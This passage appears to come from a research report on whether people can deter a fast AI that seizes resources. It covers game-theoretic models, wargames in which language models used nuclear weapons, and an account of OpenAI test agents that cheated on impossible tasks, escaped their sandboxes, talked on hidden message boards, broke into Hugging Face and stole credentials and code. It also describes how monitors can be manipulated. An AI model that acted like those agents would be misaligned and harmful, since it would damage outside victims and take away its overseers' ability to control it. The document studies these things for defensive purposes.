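*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* examines why a strong AI might leave people something even if it cares nothing for them. In its example, the AI wants zinc that people own and can buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or punish the theft and take the zinc back. They punish only if doing so would hurt them less than the theft did. An AI that foresees this will buy the zinc if the threat of punishment is credible and steal it otherwise.

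If a theft harms people by 5 and punishing it would harm them by 8, they let it go, as in a fait accompli. If the theft would harm them by 20, they would punish it, so the AI buys instead of stealing. According to the paper, people might sensibly tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. However, the game is played only once, and people who expected a hundred small thefts might punish the first one at a loss to discourage the rest.

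The paper then assumes that punishment is impossible and weakens people's position in three steps. At first, people can still move to a rival AI's territory, so an AI that takes too much loses its producers. When there is no rival to flee to, a patient AI still has a reason to leave people enough to keep working, as an autocrat taxes subjects instead of robbing them. Suppose the AI can either steal 100 now and 10 in every later period, or take 40 in every period. Taking 40 is better if the AI values next period's income at least two-thirds as much as this period's.

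In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's model of trade between bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa. It suggests that speed can't defeat a threat to withhold production, because even a very fast AI can't seize zinc that nobody has mined yet.

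In this paper, a patient AI leaves people with something because it wants their future output, whereas in Saklakov's a patient AI rebels to secure its own future. The results differ because the AI's reward in Saklakov's model continues unchanged without people. If a takeover with C at 1 also halved the reward at each later step, the same patient AI would cooperate, because it would get 50.25 by cooperating and 48.5 by rebelling.

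All of this depends on people producing something that the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. The paper appeals to comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, it may gain by leaving work such as mining to them and spending its own time on harder problems. That shows why trading with people could be better for the AI than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than taking the land and energy they live on for other uses.

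### Which kind of speed?

When Goldstein, and Rendall and colleagues, worry about fast AI, they mostly mean how quickly its capabilities might grow, not how quickly it acts. An AI that doubles its abilities every month could still need an hour to steal a file that a system with fixed abilities could steal in a second. Rendall and colleagues also discuss reaction times, but in crises between states, where automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide.

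Generous and colleagues come closest to working out how speed would affect a threat. They warn that a rogue AI could combine human or superhuman abilities with "the speed, reach, and scale of software", but they don't analyze what that speed would do to a threat.

Neither Salib and Goldstein's game nor the models of Saklakov, Clark and the economics paper include a reaction time. The claim that machine speed would weaken human threats is therefore an inference, not a finding of these works.

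### Physical limits and nuclear retaliation

Although software can be copied in seconds, factories take years to build. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics, including Fearon, think even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The sceptics' point is about economic growth, but it applies to conflict too. An AI that wanted its own power stations or weapons would need materials, machinery and probably many human workers, and people would have months to notice.

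This objection is strong for some acts but very weak for others. An AI needs no factory to copy stolen data, change a password or move onto rented servers. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems, which could also be quick. After a seizure like this, people may still have plenty of time before the AI can do much with what it has taken, so a response a week later might be soon enough.

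People's physical defences are also slow to change. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first submarine in the US Navy's new Columbia class began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up research, it might find weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different means of retaliation ready, so that one discovery can't defeat them all, though they warn that this could start an arms race.

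In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could end it by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon's reason is that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

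Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot currently conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how an AI would find a submarine. Searching an ocean takes sensors, which somebody has to build and put in the water, and the submarine's owner can respond in the meantime. Fearon seems to have the better argument on the narrow question of whether a surviving response can outlast a very clever opponent, at least for the early years of such an AI.

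Nuclear weapons might not deter an AI. Fearon is writing about states, which have cities and populations to lose. An AI might run in data centres scattered among the people it threatens, and a government would be very reluctant to bomb its own suburbs to destroy those data centres. Fearon also warns that advanced AI could spread the ability to make weapons of mass destruction and could undermine social cohesion. An AI that set people against one another might not need to destroy a nuclear arsenal if the arsenal's owners could no longer agree to use it.

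### Dependence on people

An AI needs electricity, spare parts and somebody to replace failed equipment. As long as people provide these, they can respond to a seizure by withholding them, even long afterwards, and speed gives the AI no particular advantage against this. Clark includes this dependence in the value of removing people. If the AI succeeds, it recovers the whole discount d but loses S, the value of what people supplied, so it ends up worse off if S is greater than d.

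Clark also explains that this protection is narrower than it looks, because humanity as a whole supplies the electricity and spare parts, but only a few operators, companies and regulators can switch off the AI. An AI that locked out those few would lose very little of what it needs. The power company might keep supplying a data centre without knowing that its owners had lost control of it. Even if it did know, cutting the power could harm hospitals or businesses that relied on the same machines. The AI would also depend less on people if robots took over more of the maintenance.

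### Defenders with AI of their own

People could use AI to monitor other AIs and detect an intrusion in less than a second, but detection is often the shortest part of the human decision cycle. In the earlier data-theft example, instant detection would cut the operators' response time only from 45 minutes to 40. To keep up with a fast AI, defenders would also have to let their own AI make the decision, and so rely on an automatic response.

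They would also have to trust it. If developers trained both systems in the same way, a flaw in one might well be present in the other. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems, and an attacking AI could try the same on a monitor. Generous and colleagues point out that developers now train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, and compare this to handing an adversary one's war plans. Keeping some of those methods secret might help the defenders more than a faster monitor would.

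Even so, AI can help people after the event. It could search records to find out which system was responsible, or restore damaged machines from backups. Faster attribution and easier recovery would both make punishment more likely, even if the defenders were far too slow to stop the act.

### An AI that doesn't mind punishment

Generous and colleagues doubt whether people could hurt a rogue AI and whether it would weigh losses as a human adversary would. People could try to regain the ability to hurt it, but a better means of retaliation won't help deter an AI that doesn't weigh losses that way. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues instead that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid waste and so to respond to penalties. Neither paper tests its claim on a real system.

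In the threshold formula, an AI that is indifferent to shutdown and retraining has both c and s at 0. Punishment could stop it from gaining by theft only if the punishment were certain and took back what it stole. But the same AI has no reason to escape, because it doesn't mind being shut down. Some researchers hope to design AIs that are indifferent in roughly this way. If they succeed, they will remove one reason for an AI to resist people, but also one of the main threats people could make. People would then have to rely mostly on denial, and the AI's speed would matter more.

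### Many AIs

Almost all the models treat AI as a single player, but there may be millions of copies of many different systems. Goldstein considers the objection that AIs could not coordinate well enough to fight a war. He thinks they might learn to, starting with something like a labor strike at a company that employs AI workers and moving on to shared research, mutual protection and eventually taxes. They could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do in civil wars, and a swarm of identical agents might not need one.

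Most of these paths would take a long time and leave traces, which weakens the speed premise. Each AI might act within seconds, but persuading thousands of them to join a risky venture could take weeks, and any one of them might report the plan. But Saklakov warns that if even one AI would gain by seizing power, its attempt could draw the others and their human operators into a conflict that most of them didn't want.

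Punishment is also harder to target when there are many AIs. Suppose that one copy of a model steals computing power and the developers, unable to tell which copy did it, shut down every copy. This punishes the thief, but it also shows every other AI that good behaviour is no protection, which raises s for all of them.

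## Wargames and simulations with fast machines

A wargame puts players in an invented crisis and records what they decide. In some wargames about AI, people command machines or respond to them, which can reveal what a government would lack in a crisis. In others, language models (AI systems that produce text) play the leaders of hostile states, which shows how those models react to threats under a particular set of rules.

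### Commanding autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, held an early wargame of this kind for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study of how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence between states. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve. This resembles Schelling's burnt bridge, since a commander who lets a machine decide when to fire leaves the other side with the last clear chance to avoid a clash. But RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, so the machine might fire even after an opponent pulls back.

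*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a similar trade-off. Speed can make a threatened punishment more credible because the target has little time to block it. But speed can also undermine reassurance, because the target may doubt that, if it complied, anyone could halt the punishment in time. People who used fast machines to threaten an AI would face the same difficulty.

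The rules of a wargame determine how fast and capable its machines are. For example, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. RAND's result therefore shows one way that speed could cause escalation, but not how likely real weapons are to cause it.

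### A cyberattack by AI agents

In a later set of RAND exercises, the AI was the opponent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the opening turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. By the next turn, about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

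Uncertainty about the attacker made it very hard to choose a response. Players considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both. Until it knew more, it could safely take only measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

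The players also had problems that faster attribution would not have solved. In every session, they wanted to shut down the most dangerous or vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that built and ran the machines, and some of those companies might be abroad. Some players suggested physical off switches, in case the attacker had compromised the machines' software. In one session, players pointed out that the agents had probably also compromised much of the telephone and internet infrastructure that people would need to coordinate a response.

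Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. But the scenario goes well beyond a fait accompli, because agents that undermine armies and economies across the world are much closer to using brute force. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how officials would respond to a smaller seizure.

The players asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis, but against the AI they mainly wanted ways to counterattack and to work out its motives. This is understandable, because they could hardly threaten an opponent that would not communicate and had no known interests. The designers made the AI this way, so the exercise can't show whether threats would work on an AI that did communicate.

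The exercise also did not measure how quickly officials could respond. The designers had written both turns in advance, so the agents would have spread just as far if the players had decided in five minutes. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players rapid attribution in future runs, which would show whether earlier knowledge leads them to a better response.

RAND Europe has since used the same format with officials from other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

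### Last resorts against a rogue AI

Players in the American exercise suggested ways to attack the rogue agents, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines the pulse weapons and two other drastic options. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

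| Option | How usable it is | What it would do to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or in space, to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses | Needs many suitable warheads and ways to deliver them | Massive damage to infrastructure, especially the power supply, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings may shield the AI's computers |
| Shutting down the internet | Faces formidable technical and logistical barriers | Severe disruption of essential services | The internet has many alternative routes |
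| Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for resources | Still speculative | New dangers if people lose control of it too | A sophisticated rogue AI might defeat it |

Vermeer gives more numbers for the electromagnetic pulse than for the other options. One nuclear explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres might have similar protection. The AI could therefore survive while people lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions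 for the start of a nuclear attack.

These measures would make poor threats against a limited seizure, though Vermeer doesn't study them as threats. An AI that had taken a tenth of a data centre's processors could be confident that nobody would set off nuclear weapons to get them back. A threat to cut the power to that data centre would be much more believable, but Vermeer leaves out local measures because they could not stop an AI that had spread worldwide. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against such an AI, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis.

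This gives people a reason to respond while an AI is still in only a few places. The relevant delay, from the AI's escape to its worldwide spread, might be much longer than the few seconds it needs to copy itself to one new machine.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two imaginary nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

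On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory. A large enough lead in territory won the game immediately.

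In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how far each model escalated and how often it beat the other two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
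| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The 7% for Gemini represents only one game, and the 14% for GPT-5.2 only two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions both times, but the game escalated them to all-out war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more drastic one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

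Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight available actions that were concessions or forms of surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

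The 25% is closer to a measure of compellence than to a success rate for deterrence. A side that threatens nuclear war in the middle of a fight often wants its opponent to pull back. A threat that only stops an opponent from escalating has still deterred it, but the opponent has not de-escalated. The rules also penalised backing down, because a side that escalated less than its opponent generally lost territory. To find out what the threats achieved, a researcher would have to replay the same situations without them.

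Payne found that the few threats that did deter came from players that had already shown they would follow through. A reputation for honesty did not help by itself. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and usually did. Its opponents believed it and escalated, and it lost these games even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal.

### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in the 12 games where the scenario set a deadline. On Payne's scale, which goes up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. At 175 a player is making nuclear gestures, and at 850 it is threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

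In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, just before the deadline, it chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats.

Payne attributes the change to the prospect of certain defeat. He suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a strong enough reason could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company can prove this. His explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which a threat deters an AI less if the AI expects to lose by doing nothing.

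The game's rules may be another reason. The opponent has no turn in which to retaliate if a strike comes on the last turn or gains enough territory to win at once. Such a strike has the timing of a fait accompli, though not its limited scale. But only the end of the game prevents a response, and a real victim could still respond the next day. A model that exploits a game's final turn might therefore behave differently if it expected the world to continue afterwards.

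The effect of the deadlines is also uncertain because the games with deadlines had different stories from the games without them. GPT-5.2's games without a deadline were about defending allies and about rising and declining powers. Its games with one included threats to the survival of its government and fears of a nuclear first strike. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. He could do so by running the same story with and without a deadline.

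### Do the rules cause the escalation?

Earlier studies also found that language models tend to escalate. Payne cites work from 2024 in which several models escalated in simplified conflicts, and a simulated US–China crisis in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

A small experiment had a different result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. In the original version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

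League and Dawson suggest that models may escalate because of the goals a game gives them, rather than a general tendency to escalate. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than its goals, since players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They admit they don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the way players choose moves. Until somebody does this, their result is a reason to doubt that Payne's 95% would hold in other games, but it isn't a failed replication.

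Payne's results suggest that the choice of model matters too. In his scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games, but the rules were the same, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. Most plausibly, a model's training and the goal it receives both affect how far it escalates.

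This matters for AI agents because people usually give them an explicit task. An agent told to finish a job may be more like League and Dawson's aggressive player than like the players that set their own aims. But a task such as repairing a website, unlike winning a border dispute, doesn't require defeating a rival. An experiment on deterring agents would need to use the kinds of tasks that agents perform.

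Running more games would not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the wrong weight every time. Models may also repeat history when they seem to be making a decision. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation in the game. A model in a nuclear crisis might similarly repeat Cold War writing about threats, including Schelling's.

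### Playing a leader

The threats in Payne's games were against imaginary countries. If nuclear war destroyed a country, the model playing its president lost a game, but nobody switched the model off or retrained it. The games therefore can't show whether a model would give up computing power, or return what it had taken, to avoid being switched off or retrained.

Payne also gave the models characters to play. One leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable and willing to take risks. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. The characters are therefore unlikely to explain why Claude behaved differently from GPT-5.2, but they could still have made all three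 models more aggressive.

An experiment on deterring AI would have to threaten the model's own task or its continued operation. For instance, researchers could give copies of an agent the chance to steal extra computing time that they need for a job, and tell some of them that operators will cancel the job if they discover the theft. Even if the warned copies stole less often, it would be unclear whether the penalty deterred them or they had simply learned to follow warnings.

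### Adding a difference in speed

In Payne's games, neither side could act faster than the other, because both moved on the same turn however long a model took to choose. The RAND exercise with rogue agents gave people a week between turns and didn't let the agents respond to what those people decided. Neither design can therefore test whether machine speed defeats a deterrent threat.

Designers could add speed to Payne's game by giving one side ten moves for each move by the other. They could then compare games in which the slower side can still retaliate after losing territory with games in which it can't. If the faster side seized territory equally often in both, the prospect of retaliation would not be deterring it.

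In games with human players, researchers could assign the AI's speed at random. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. A similar experiment could give some groups an hour to interrupt a theft by an AI and others only a minute, and let all of them punish it the next day. The groups with a minute should interrupt far fewer thefts. If they were also less willing to punish the theft, speed would be weakening deterrence by punishment as well as by denial.

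## What AI agent incidents show about detection and response times

Real incidents show how long people take to react, whereas wargame designers decide in advance how long players have. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got out of closed environments several times. In the most serious case, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

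The agents in that case were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into as intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found a way to contact one another and then the outside world.

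Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They did not examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incidents, so the times for those steps rely on OpenAI's own account.

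### Four incidents in eight weeks

| What the agents did | First noticed | Traced to OpenAI's agents | Public account | Response | Was it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: reached the internet against the rules | About the same time, by an internal team | At the same time | 5 August | None in OpenAI's timeline | No. Agents reached outside again on 4 June |
| 26 June: took administrator control of an internal software service | Partly on 27 June, fully on 5 July | 27 June | 5 August | OpenAI let the test run on, then took the service offline on 5 July | OpenAI rebuilt the service by 6 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July |
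| 11–13 July: broke into Hugging Face | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI shut down the main model by 23 July | Partly. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, but copied data stayed copied |
| 9–19 July: attacked OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | 19 July | 5 August | OpenAI began stopping the test the same day | OpenAI removed the intruders' access and began rebuilding the systems |

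OpenAI gave the 5 August account in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from a video of the talk.

The incidents are connected through the model behind most of the July attack, an experimental one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI says it trained this model during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board and a way onto the internet. If the model learned from those weeks to look for message boards and internet access, the slow response in May and June affected its later behaviour as well as giving the agents extra time. OpenAI's report doesn't establish that the model learned this, but the agents rebuilt a message board within about a day of restarting.

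### How quickly the agents moved

Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The first breach of Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The table shows how long after that each later gain came, calculated from OpenAI's timeline. The last entry is from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

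| Time since the first breach | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 26 minutes | Stolen Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board |
| 11.5 hours | Agents were running their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| Under 25 hours | They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines |
| 36 hours | They had database credentials and dozens of keys to outside services |
| 44 hours | They had copied private source code |
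| 58 hours | They carried out their last recorded action |

The operators in the earlier example, who needed 45 minutes to respond, would have been 19 minutes too late to keep the credentials off the message board. But they would have responded almost 11 hours before the agents ran their first command, and even a team that took a day and a half could have protected the source code. Machine speed was decisive for the opening theft, but the more serious gains came slowly enough for people to prevent them if they had known about the attack.

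The agents also worked more slowly than the total number of actions suggests. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, the busiest day. That is an average of one every 11 seconds across a campaign that involved hundreds of agents. A single agent may have been no faster than a skilled person at any particular step.

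Forlini (2026) reports for Fortune, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face says that such agents let an attacker test far more approaches and replace failed ones much faster. Interruption alone does little to deter such an attacker.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The agents lost access that Monday. If Hugging Face also detected them that day, detection took at least 43 of the 58 hours, and deciding and acting took less than 15.

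Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, according to noze, but nobody connected them in time or treated them as urgent enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay, though the company doesn't say by how much.

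Hugging Face uses language models to sort real warnings from the daily noise, and it credits them with first detecting the intrusion. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, including Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff had to set up an openly available Chinese model on their own machines instead. The attacking agents were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test.

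Cutting off access seems to have worked, but the attack may also have ended partly because the test was already winding down. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, but it could not find out why. The remaining agents went on to copy the source code.

### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had more warning than Hugging Face did. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, where they found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The agents had taken control of that service less than two days earlier. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

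Most of the delay in June came from that decision. People noticed something and attributed it within two days, then let the agents continue for another eight, so an instant alarm would have saved little time.

The agents' activity eventually overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Investigators then discovered the full extent of the agents' control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weakness. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents got back onto the public internet by another route.

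According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' contact with one another. Staff below them had seen the board twice. In a large organisation, whoever notices a problem has to tell someone with the authority to act, and this can take longer than all the other steps combined. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

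After the agents regained internet access, eleven and a half days passed before the next alert in OpenAI's timeline, at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. This time the staff did decide to stop the test, and began doing so at 17:37. A lot happened in those five and a half hours:

- At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the underlying machines.
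- At 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which OpenAI's staff deleted eight hours later.
- At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the problem that the test had actually set it.

A response time of five and a half hours is not slow for a Sunday, since an investigator has to find out what an alert means before shutting down work that may be harmless. But in that time the agents gained much more than they had when the alarm went off, and a quicker decision would clearly have helped in this case.

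### Finding out whose agents they were

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI, which did not know that the agents were its own, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether they had taken any OpenAI data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had stolen them. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution took nine days from the first breach and four from the public announcement. Each company had held part of the evidence, and they identified the source within a day of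 comparing it.

Luck played a part. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have kept believing for some time that it was a bystander, at least until someone at Hugging Face followed up the server name.

Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. The players in RAND's exercise about a rogue AI faced a similar danger, because they couldn't tell an attack by China from an accident. In July 2026 the uncertainty lasted only a few days and the damage was slight, but a government under pressure to retaliate might not have waited that long.

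With enough effort, investigators could trace acts to individual agents. METR's report identifies the agent that started the main message board and the one that found the first way into Hugging Face. But many of the agents had stopped running long before anyone identified them, so nobody could have punished them individually. Anything OpenAI did afterwards would affect only other copies of the model.

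### What people could undo

Hugging Face closed the openings the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no changes to the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI began removing the files its agents had left on the outside account. These steps took away access that the agents could have used again.

Nobody could undo the copying. Agents had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and had seen five datasets that seem to contain test problems and solutions. Replacing a password makes a stolen copy worthless, but no similar step does this for source code or test answers.

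The harm was still small. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was only a simulation. The agents had the access to do a great deal of damage but apparently had no reason to, which a defender could not have counted on at the time.

Other organisations lost some control too. According to Forlini, OpenAI said its models got into four accounts on four services. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had left a program open to the internet, and the agents used that program as a base from 9 July. Modal's own systems were not compromised.

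One theft shows why an undetected gain can be worse than a fast one. On 13 July, agents stole a digital key that let them create administrator passes to OpenAI's internal software service. Nobody noticed, so the key still worked six days later, when agents running on a different experimental model found it among the files left behind and used it to regain control. If OpenAI had discovered the theft within five days, it could have changed the key in time.

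### A late shutdown that still worked

OpenAI expanded its response over the ten days after it identified its agents. On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym test completely and at first denied all outside network access to the research systems involved. By 23 July it had shut down work that used the experimental model and closely related models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It moved the model's files into restricted storage, where METR says even OpenAI's researchers could not use the model.

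In the terms of the earlier models, OpenAI had a surviving response. Its main shutdown came twelve days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and nothing the agents had done made it fail. They had come uncomfortably close to being able to do so, since they held credentials for the monitoring tool and administrator control of some research systems. But OpenAI's timeline records no attempt to disable the tool and no copy of the model leaving the company's machines. The shutdown would not have stopped a copy running elsewhere.

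Willingness to respond varied much more than ability. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June and chose not to, but in late July the company gave up a whole line of research. This looks like the pattern in Dan Altman's data, in which victims tolerate small losses and fight over large ones, but the resemblance may be superficial. The staff in June didn't knowingly accept a loss, because they didn't know how much control the agents had. They may have thought the test was just behaving oddly.

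OpenAI withdrew an experimental model that took part in the attack but kept a commercial one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in service. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards that the test had left out. METR used the same model in August to analyse the attack. An AI trying to work out from this case what happens to models that misbehave would find mixed evidence.

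### Comparing AI and human times

In the incident, the AI agents went from one command on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This doesn't establish that AI agents can break into a company far faster than human hackers can, because no human team attacked the same systems under the same conditions. An expert team might have taken days or a single evening. There were also hundreds of agents, so a fair comparison would have to specify the size of the human team.

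On the defenders' side, Hugging Face says AI let it analyse its records in hours instead of the usual days. This estimate comes from the people who did the work, and no second team did it by hand for comparison. The analysis also reconstructed events afterwards, which speeds up attribution but does not help interrupt an attack.

METR's experience suggests that AI agents speed up an investigation but introduce errors. Its three investigators spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, which METR says people could not have done in the time available. But the agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. A quick answer of that quality might be worse than a slow one for a defender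 deciding whom to punish.

### The penalty the agents expected

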